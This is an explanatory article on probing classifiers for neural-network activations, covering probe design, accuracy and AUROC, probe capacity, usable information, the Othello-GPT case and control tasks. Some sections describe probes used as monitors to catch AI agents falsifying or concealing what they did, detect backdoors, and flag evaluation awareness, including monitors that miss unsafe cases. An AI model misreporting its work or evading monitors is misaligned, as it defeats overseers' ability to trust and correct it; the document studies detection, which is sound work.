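# How probe design and training affect what probes show about neural networks

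## What a probe is and what its accuracy measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The property might be whether a word is a noun, whether a review is favourable, or whether an AI agent's report of its work is false. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at each stage of its computation. Companies have also begun to use them as monitors, because a probe reuses numbers the network already computes and so requires very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks.

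Researchers usually report a probe's result as a single number, such as 92% accuracy. That number depends partly on the network and partly on the probe, the examples and how the probe was trained on them.

### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each layer adds something to every vector and hands on the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

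$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The attention step moves information between token positions, and the MLP step transforms the vector at each position separately. At layer 0, a vector reflects little more than the token at its position. By the middle layers, the vector at a full stop may carry information about the whole sentence before it.

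An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A 200-token text in a 32-layer model yields 6,600 activations, counting layer 0. Activations change with the input, but the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes, do not. A probing experiment keeps the weights frozen and trains only the probe.

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces probing to neuroscience, where brain-imaging studies in the early 2000s used classifiers trained on patterns of activity in the human visual cortex. In language processing, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the field's main critical review, names two 2015 studies of word vectors as perhaps the earliest. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers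 placed at many points in a network. They fitted a probe at each of 17 points in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last point, with one tiny rise along the way, although nothing in the network's training required the middle layers to make the classes easy to separate.

### From a network to a score

*AgentDecept* (2026) is a typical modern example, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in apps such as email and shopping accounts, under pressure that may lead them to misreport what they did. To test whether a probe could detect the misreporting, the experimenters ran complete transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model with frozen weights, and stored the layer-27 activations for the text the agent had written, after which they no longer needed the network.

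Each transcript also needs a label, so a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, checked every transcript three times for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so the experimenters had the same model write extra dialogues from 12 scenario templates. The probe therefore learns to predict Gemini's labels, which have errors of their own.

Experimenters then split the data into three sets. They fit the probe on the training set, use the validation set for decisions such as where to put the alarm threshold, and compute the final score on the test set. The sets must not overlap in content. Kramár and colleagues, for example, share no prompt between any two of their sets. If the data were split token by token, tokens from the same text would land in different sets, and the probe could do well by recognising the text.

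*AgentDecept* then fits one probe per label. A probe scores every token in the agent's messages, and the highest token score becomes the transcript's score. The final test used real transcripts from Gemini agents, 37 with falsification and 295 without. Gemini produced these transcripts, and GLM only read them. High accuracy on this test therefore shows that falsification is readable in GLM's activations as it processes the text, but it is not evidence about Gemini's activations.

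### The logistic-regression probe

For a yes-or-no property the usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose each activation had three numbers instead of thousands, and training had produced $w = (0.8,\ 0.5,\ -1)$ and $b = 0.4$. For the activation $h = (2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$, the total is $1.6 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.0$, and $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$, so the probe gives a 73% probability that the property is present. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction.

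Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy loss small on the training examples. The loss for one example is $-\ln p$ if the property is present and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is absent, so for the prediction above the loss is 0.31 if correct and 1.31 if wrong. Most experimenters add a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights, called regularisation, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can otherwise fit chance patterns in the training examples. Many also standardise the activations first, subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its spread. *AgentDecept* does this, as does *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of errors that can be detected with probes but not from the model's own confidence.

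Alain and Bengio point out that this kind of probe is convenient because its training problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. A probe with hidden layers lacks that guarantee, and two training runs from different random starting points can produce different probes.

### Accuracy, error rates and AUROC

Suppose a probe gives two deceptive test transcripts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the probe flags a transcript as deceptive.

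Accuracy is the share of transcripts the probe classifies correctly, here three out of five. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest transcripts it flags as deceptive, here one in three. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of deceptive transcripts it fails to flag, here one in two. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises accuracy to four in five and reduces the FNR to zero without changing the probe itself.

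Accuracy misleads when the property is rare. If 10 transcripts in 1,000 are deceptive, a probe that never fires is 99% accurate and catches nothing. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with ties counted as half:

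$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

The five transcripts make six deceptive-honest pairs. The deceptive one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples backwards. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC near 0.3 for a probe direction meant to tell test questions from ordinary conversations. The experimenters had calibrated its cut-off on two benchmarks and got this result on a third, in one model, when they averaged over tokens. The two groups were still partly separable, but a monitor with that calibration would have been wrong more often than right.

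AUROC also has a weakness, because it averages over every threshold, including impractical ones. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold is set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe catches 7 of the 37 falsifying transcripts (18.9%). At 2% it catches 21, and at 5% it catches all of them. With so few transcripts, a difference of a few would change these percentages considerably, but the AUROC alone gives little indication of how many the probe misses at a 1% false alarm rate.

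The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. The weights reflect how rare attacks are among real requests.

### Four claims that rest on a probe score

People build ordinary classifiers to get answers right. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) argues that a probing classifier has a further aim, to quantify how easy a property is to decode from the representation. Researchers cite probe scores to support at least four different claims, and evidence that supports one well can be nearly worthless for another.

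The most modest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe can predict it from the activations. A held-out score clearly above a suitable baseline supports this claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a layer's activations predict which prompts a model will refuse, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal.

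The words "of some stated kind" are essential because a probe of unlimited power would do at least as well on the raw input as on any later layer. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the label than the earlier layer did. Ivanova and colleagues explain that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", since objects may be decodable from the retina although the retina does not recognise them. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person would recognise the lion in time to run only from the photograph. Probe accuracy therefore measures information in a form that a particular kind of probe can use, and researchers disagree about how powerful that probe should be. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy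 that "the property is not encoded", since another probe might have found it.

Researchers often use probes to claim that one layer, or one model, encodes a property better than another. This requires the same probe, data and tuning on both sides, and an estimate of how much the difference would vary on a fresh sample, because a mismatch in the setup or chance variation can also produce a gap between two scores. Even a fair comparison needs interpreting. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of language models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions, found that the best layer for one Llama model was layer 0, with an AUROC of 0.702. Layer 0 holds the token vectors before any processing, so the signal came from the wording of the questions, and the study makes no monitoring claim for that model.

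The claim that the network uses the property is causal, so researchers can test it only by changing the activations and observing the output. In the refusal example, an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the decision to refuse. The probe would then predict refusals well from information that plays no part in producing them. One way researchers test for this is to erase the property from the activations and check whether the model behaves differently.

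A claim that a probe will work as a monitor is about future decisions, so it needs a threshold fixed in advance and error rates measured on data like those the monitor will be used on. False alarms should also be counted over the unit that matters in use, which may be a whole task rather than a single attempt. Gao considers an agent that makes several attempts at one task. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold locked beforehand for 5% false alarms. Gao labels this result insufficiently supported because the test had required at least 40 unsafe cases, but zero out of 38 is hard to attribute to chance.

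A high AUROC also doesn't show that an alarm fires early. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms for answers in which a language model falls into a loop. One alarm is a trivial rule that reads no activations and fires when the answer hits its length limit. It has the highest AUROC on two of the models, about 0.999, but it fires only on the last token, when the loop has already filled the answer.

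A monitor can work even if it reads nothing that the network uses. It can rely on a side effect of the behaviour, as long as the two keep reliably occurring together. Barez and colleagues accept this for probes that detect hidden backdoors in models, where the purpose is to flag the backdoor and explaining the mechanism can come later.

### The experimenter's choices

Belinkov writes a probe's score as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, where $g$ is the probe, $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{D}_O$ is the data used to train the network, and $\mathcal{D}_P$ is the data used to train and test the probe. An experimenter who uses an already trained network still controls $g$ and $\mathcal{D}_P$, both of which involve many decisions.

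| Choice | What there is to decide | A setting in use |
|---|---|---|
| Probe form | Linear, with hidden layers (MLP), or with learned attention over tokens | Logistic regression (*AgentDecept*) |
| Layer | One fixed in advance, or the best of many | One from the middle of the model (Kramár and colleagues) |
| Token position | Last token, a chosen token, or all of them | Every token the agent wrote (*AgentDecept*) |
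| Pooling | How to combine many tokens into one score | Highest token score (*AgentDecept*) |
| Data | Which texts, whose labels, how many examples | Real transcripts plus synthetic dialogues (*AgentDecept*) |
| Regularisation | How heavily to penalise large weights | A squared penalty (*AgentDecept*) |
| Seed | How many random starting points to try | 100 per probe design (Kramár and colleagues) |
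| Selection rule | Which number picks the reported probe, on which data | Highest cross-validated AUROC (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*) |

Combining two probe forms, 32 layers, three pooling rules and five penalty strengths gives 960 possible probes for each random seed. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers typically choose the layer by rule of thumb or by an exhaustive sweep, which may also cover every token position.

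Selection rules differ between otherwise similar studies. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC (averaged over repeated splits of the training data), using a simple probe built from class averages. Earlier studies that it cites used trained probes to choose the layer, and one of them chose by accuracy. The rule for breaking ties can also matter. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), with 100 examples per class, every penalty strength gave a cross-validated AUROC of about 1. The experimenters broke the tie by choosing the lowest log-loss, which also takes account of how confident the predictions are. Taking the first maximum on their list would have selected the heaviest penalty, under which the trained probe reduces to the difference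 between the two class averages.

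## How powerful a probe should be

A probe's capacity is the range of labellings it can learn, which depends on its form and not on how much data it gets. Logistic regression has low capacity, while an MLP probe with wide hidden layers has high capacity. Researchers disagree about how much capacity a probe should have, and the choice matters because one probe can succeed where another fails on the same activations.

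### One set of activations, two verdicts

Suppose a layer's activations have only two coordinates, each either 0 or 1, and a property is present when exactly one of them is 1. This rule is called "exclusive or", or XOR. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the property, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not.

A linear probe reports the property when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. To label all four points correctly it needs

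$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the first and last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. No weights satisfy both, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four points right. Logistic regression trained on these points does worse, because its loss is lowest when the weights and the constant are all zero, which gives every point a probability of 50%.

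An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, $u$ and $v$, to compute a score $s$ that solves the problem:

$$u = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad v = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad s = u - 2v - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The score is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ at the two points with the property and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ at the other two.

A linear probe cannot decode XOR from this layer, but an MLP probe can decode it perfectly. Each coordinate is easy to read on its own, and the MLP's hidden units combine them. Much of the dispute over probe capacity is about whether to attribute that computation to the network or to the probe.

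### The case for simple probes

The main worry about powerful probes is that, if the activations losslessly encode the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them (Hewitt and Liang, 2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*).

The argument assumes that different texts always produce different activations, and that the label depends only on the text, as a word's part of speech does. It also assumes that the probe can learn any function of the activations. Such a probe could in effect recover the text and work out the label from it, whatever the network had learned. Its success would be guaranteed, so it would not be evidence about the network.

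In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove the assumption about different texts for the usual kind of language model, which reads from left to right. They show that two different prompts give different activations at the last token, except for a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of landing in, and that ordinary training does not move a network into that set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two with the same activation. Since the proof covers networks at initialisation, an unlimited probe would do as well on an untrained network as on a trained one.

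Different activations can still be very hard to tell apart. Among the 100,000 prompts tested on Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were only 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, in about 28 seconds each, but their method differs greatly from an ordinary probe. It runs candidate tokens through the network to find a match, and it needs the activations at every position. They leave an efficient method for a single last-token activation to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that the input has a single correct reconstruction and that the difficulty is computing it.

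The lossless-encoding argument therefore strictly holds only for a probe that nobody can train, but it still gives good reason for caution with real probes. Hewitt and Liang found that common MLP probes could also learn labels assigned to words at random, so they proposed measuring selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the random-label control task.

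Another argument for linear probes is that they read activations much as the network itself does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which probes models for what they have inferred about an opponent in a game, points out that the parts of a transformer take in activations through linear projections, apart from a rescaling step. The scores for the next token are a linear function of the final activation, so at that last step information can influence the output only if it is linearly available.

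This works well for the final layer but less well for earlier ones. An MLP layer applies a nonlinearity after its first linear projection, so two of its hidden units could compute XOR just as the probe above did. Ivanova and colleagues object more generally that most transformations between layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe can underestimate what the next layer can use.

### The case for powerful probes

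Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reach the opposite recommendation by first asking what a probe measures. They propose mutual information, the amount by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Writing $T$ for the label and $R$ for the activation,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the activation is known.

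Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because that requires the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q$ instead, and its average loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ has two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The second part measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over activations, and it is never negative. It follows that

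$$I(T;R) \ \ge\ H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues measured 3.61 bits of uncertainty beforehand and a loss of 0.23 bits for their best probe on BERT, a language model from 2018. The activations therefore hold at least about 3.38 bits about the label. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have given 3.11, and the missing 0.27 bits would have been a fault of the measurement.

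On this view, capping a probe's capacity means choosing a less accurate measurement. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They reject Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has merely learned the task. If the goal is to measure information, a probe that learns the task from the activations has shown that the information is there.

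The same reasoning then undermines the purpose of the measurement. Because the network computes its activations from the sentence alone, they can't hold more information about the label than the sentence does. This is the limit behind "decoding from the retina", and information theorists call it the data-processing inequality. If every sentence also gives different activations, the computation can be reversed, and the activations can't hold less information either. The two amounts are equal:

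$$I(T;\text{activations}) = I(T;\text{sentence})$$

Here "activations" means the activations for the whole sentence. In a left-to-right model, the activation at an early word contains nothing about the words after it.

Every layer of every network that keeps sentences distinct, trained or not, thus contains as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representations.

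Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Since BERT's activations identify the word, they must hold at least as much information as the fastText vector. Yet the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8%. In Turkish it was 4.2% lower. The true difference cannot be negative, so the negative results come from probes that had not learned everything available from limited data. Even the best of 50 MLPs gave an estimate that depended on how easy the activations were to learn from.

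Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead of probe size or total information. Ease of extraction is close to what advocates of simple probes already wanted to measure. Both sides accept that activations may preserve the whole input, but they disagree about whether limiting the probe distorts the measurement or is part of its definition.

### Information that a stated probe can use

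Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits into the definition. They first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](T)\big]$$

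Usable information, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over the best member of the family that does not see the activation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

In the XOR example, when the four points are equally common, the label has one bit of uncertainty. The best logistic regression predicts 50% for every point, which removes none of that uncertainty, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. MLP probes can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for them is 1 bit.

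Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. In principle the encrypted text determines the plain text, so the two carry the same mutual information about any topic label. Ordinary text classifiers can use almost none of that information before decryption and a good deal of it afterwards. Similarly, a layer that computed XOR and stored the result in a separate coordinate would raise the linearly usable information from 0 bits to 1. Measuring usable information therefore gives researchers a reason to compare layers, which measuring total information does not.

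The definition of usable information does not determine which family of probes to use. For the XOR activations, zero bits and one bit are both correct answers, depending on the family. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes and Pimentel and colleagues' MLPs can both be said to estimate usable information, but for different families. Under this definition, a reported number is incomplete unless the family is named.

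Xu and colleagues also show that a more flexible family usually needs more data for the same guarantee, because their bound on the error of an estimate from $N$ examples includes a term for the family's complexity. Pimentel and Cotterell also address limited data in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They concede that the 2020 analysis described a limit in which probing makes little sense, since someone with unlimited data and computation would have no use for a pretrained network. They also find usable information insufficient, because it assumes the best member of the family is already known, however few examples there are. They instead measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. With very few examples, their learner got less information from BERT's long activations than from ignoring the activations, because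 it overfitted.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a principle for narrowing the choice of probe family. Rotating, stretching or shifting a layer's activations doesn't affect a network's behaviour if the next layer's weights undo the change. A probe family should therefore be able to learn the same labellings before and after such a change. Linear probes meet this requirement, and so do probes that add squares and products of coordinates. The principle rules out some arbitrary families but allows both of these, even though only the second can solve XOR, using $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$.

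### Letting the research goal decide

Ivanova and colleagues argue that no single level of capacity is right, because probing studies have different aims. Some of the five aims they distinguish call for an encoder, which predicts activations from known features rather than the reverse.

| Aim | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a property can be predicted at all | No limit on capacity |
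| Find out which of two sets of features matches the activations better | Preferably an encoder; capacity can be unlimited if the two sets are comparable |
| Find activity to erase or alter in a causal experiment | No theoretical limit on capacity |
| Find out whether later parts of the network could easily use the property | A decoder that imitates those later parts |
| Describe how the activations are organised | A simple form, because the form is itself the hypothesis |

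Building a monitor is closest to the first aim. If an MLP makes fewer errors than a linear probe on realistic new data, it doesn't matter for monitoring that the MLP computed part of the answer itself. It matters a great deal to someone claiming that a network has arranged a property along a single direction, which only a linear probe can test.

This advice turns the disagreement into questions that evidence can help answer. For example, how well a linear probe imitates the next layer depends on the network's architecture. Ivanova and colleagues also ask researchers who limit a probe's form to say precisely why. Their scheme is less helpful when a study has several aims at once, such as using the same probe to prove that a concept exists, describe its form and change behaviour.

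*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses probes of two different capacities to predict where steering will work. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The study compares how often the right token can be read from a layer with the model's own output projection and how often it can be read after a small trained MLP has corrected the activation. A large gap means that the information is present in a form the output projection does not read, so steering is expected to fail there. The gap alone doesn't prove that the encoding is nonlinear, since a trained linear probe might find the information along another direction.

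A probe's capacity makes little difference to many comparisons. Belinkov notes that several studies got higher scores from complex probes but saw the same relative trends, though he calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also found that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing its conclusions. In the study of strategic play, the performance of a probe with two hidden layers declined in the same way as the linear probe's when the inference about the opponent took more steps.

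Capacity matters much more when a linear probe fails, because a more powerful probe might have succeeded. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in 2021 a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The best-known failure of a linear probe involves a board game.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and discs trapped in a line between two of the opponent's discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", never the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared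 with 93.29% before.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the state of the board by training probes to classify each of the 64 tiles as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. The rate was 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network, so training the network seemed to have made little difference. MLP probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the trained network.

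Li and colleagues' control is evidence against the possibility, raised by the lossless-encoding argument, that the MLP had worked out the board from the moves by itself. The same kind of MLP still had an error rate of 25.4% at the best layer of the untrained network, so it was not powerful enough to reconstruct the board from just any activations that preserved the moves. Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe classified one tile as a different colour, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They concluded that the network represented the board internally, in a nonlinear form.

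*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same trained network with different labels. Its linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Their error rate at the best layer was 0.4%.

| Probe and labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
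|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

Linear probes did poorly on colour because a disc's colour is the XOR of which player is to move and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours". A disc is black if black is to move and the disc is "mine", or if white is to move and the disc is "yours". If the network stores "mine or yours" along one direction, that direction means black on one move and white on the next, so the training examples for a linear colour probe cancel out. The probe can still recognise empty tiles. About 47% of tiles in Li and colleagues' data were occupied, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colours at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of tiles, close to the linear probes' actual error rate.

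*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Nanda found the pattern. Some neurons fired on every other move, and one of them responded to a particular pair of discs on odd moves and to the same pair with colours swapped on even moves. A linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was nearly perfect. Nanda suspects that the original MLP probe read two simple features, whose turn it was and whose disc it was, and computed their XOR. Before the result, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg had expected a truly nonlinear one.

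The linear directions also worked for changing the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then counted how many of the predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. With the activations unchanged, the network averaged 2.72 errors. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations step by step using the MLP probe, reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear direction reduced it to 0.10.

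Only the conclusion about the form of the representation changed. Li and colleagues had inferred from the failure of linear probes that the board had no simple linear representation, but the network does represent a closely related set of labels linearly. Their measurement was sound, since black and white are hard to read linearly from this network. Their finding that the network tracks the board and uses it to choose moves also survived, and Nanda and colleagues say their results add to the earlier work without contradicting it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained new Othello networks and could read the board linearly even from one with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested other language models by a different method and also found support for an internal board.

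This result gives some support to each side of the dispute over probe capacity. Li and colleagues would have missed the board entirely if they had used only linear probes. They found it with an MLP, but one step of the computation was hidden inside the MLP, and they attributed that step to the network.

A fair objection is that relabelling only moved the XOR from the probe to the experimenter, who computes it when preparing the labels. Nanda and colleagues admit that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. It looks like a nonlinear representation of distance, but the square may be the natural quantity for a network that calculates gravity, because gravity depends on it. For Othello, they had evidence beyond the probe's accuracy. Some of the network's attention heads look only at the current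 player's moves and others only at the opponent's, which suggests that the network itself works in terms of "mine" and "yours".

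## Control tasks and selectivity

Training a probe again on the same activations, but with random labels, shows how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang use this control task to calculate selectivity.

### Building the control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation for each word in a sentence and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task assigns tags to word types, where a word type is the word itself, however many times it occurs. "The dog chased the cat" has five words but only four word types. The construction has four steps:

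1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, giving each tag the same probability as its share of the real labels.
3. Relabel every occurrence of a word with that word's random tag, in the training and test sentences alike.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the new labels and test it on the held-out sentences.

If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for word type $v$, the labels for a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are $C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)$. Suppose the tag drawn for "run" is preposition. In the real task, "run" is labeled a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run", but in the control task it is labeled a preposition in both.

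Because the tags are random, the network's training could not have made them easy to read. A probe can still learn them because each word always has the same tag. The probe has to identify the word from the activation and match it to the tag that word had in the probe's training data.

A probe cannot recall a tag for a word it never saw, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy. If a share $s$ of the words in the test sentences also occurred in training, and guessing is right with probability $g$, then

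$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1-s)\,g.$$

For example, the ceiling is 95.5% when $s = 0.95$ and $g = 0.1$. A probe may fall short of the ceiling because it lacks the capacity to store thousands of arbitrary pairings, or because the activations make words hard to tell apart. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus this control accuracy. Low selectivity warrants caution because memorising words can help a probe on the real task too. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a post that accompanied the paper, gives a toy example in which linguists use three tags but the network separates words into only two groups. A probe that can also read word identity can memorise which words in the merged group take which tag, and so appear to find a distinction that the network does not make.

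Hewitt and Liang built a second control task, this one for grammatical dependencies, where the probe must identify the word that each word depends on (in "the dog", "the" depends on "dog"). The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed tag would not work. Instead, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last.

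### The ELMo experiment

The 2019 experiment probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the spread of transformers and has two contextual layers. The probes learned from the first contextual layer's activations on 39,832 annotated English sentences. The MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For dependencies, a bilinear probe replaced the linear one. It scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations through a learned matrix.

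| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the MLP's hidden layer added 0.1 points to accuracy on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The MLP could therefore have relied on memorised words in the real task, though these results don't prove that it did. The linear probe could also memorise a good deal, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

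On dependencies, the MLP learned the random rules slightly better than it learned English grammar. The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its results table shows that this figure comes from training with dropout. The default bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6, which is still higher than the 1.9 of an MLP with two hidden layers, though by much less than the text suggests. That MLP was the most accurate of the default probes, at 93.9%, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

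They then tried several ways of limiting what a probe can learn. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best for parts of speech. Real accuracy fell by 0.1 points to 97.2%, control accuracy fell to 80.6%, and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also helped with parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary pairings, but it greatly lowered real accuracy on dependencies. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the dependency MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, while real accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. None of these methods worked over a wide range of settings, so an experimenter has to search for a good setting.

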